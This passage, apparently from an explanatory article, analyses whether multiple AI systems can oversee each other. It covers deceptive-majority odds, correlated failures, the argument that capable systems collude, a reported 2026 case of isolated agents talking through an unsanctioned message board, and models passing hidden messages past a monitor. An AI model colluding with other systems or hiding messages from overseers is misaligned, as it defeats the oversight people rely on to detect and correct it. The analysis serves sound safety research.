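Adding systems makes a deceptive majority less likely but makes it more likely that at least one system is deceptive. The first risk matters more if a deceptive system can only cast one vote, and the second matters more if it can tamper with the other systems or pass them messages.

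The figures in the last column also depend on the systems' risks being independent. Suppose half of each system's 10% risk comes from a shared cause, such as a flaw in training data that all the developers used. The chance of a deceptive majority then stays above 5%, no matter how many systems she adds.

*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that adding systems mostly adds points of failure and makes them harder to see. According to the page, a monitor must be capable enough to understand the tricks of the system it watches, but not so capable that it might betray its users. The page predicts that sufficiently capable systems will collude, and compares people who set them against each other to children trying to govern a city of sociopaths by playing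 its factions against each other.

The comparison assumes that none of the systems is honest. If that is true, methods that need an honest majority or an honest oracle to select would not work, but this does not show a flaw in those methods when their assumptions hold. The argument is less persuasive for current models, many of which do report one another's mistakes. It is stronger if the same training methods would make every highly capable system deceptive, because variants would then be deceptive for the same reason.

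Keeping systems apart makes collusion harder, but only if the separation works. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

A perfectly isolated system has no basis for judging another system, because it never sees the other's work. The detector in the Mafia games needed several days of conversation and votes before it did much better than chance. The questioner could give C some evidence about D by letting C read D's answers without letting C reply. But D's answers could then carry a hidden message to C, and *If Anyone Builds It* claims that models can already exchange secret messages even when developers trained them separately.
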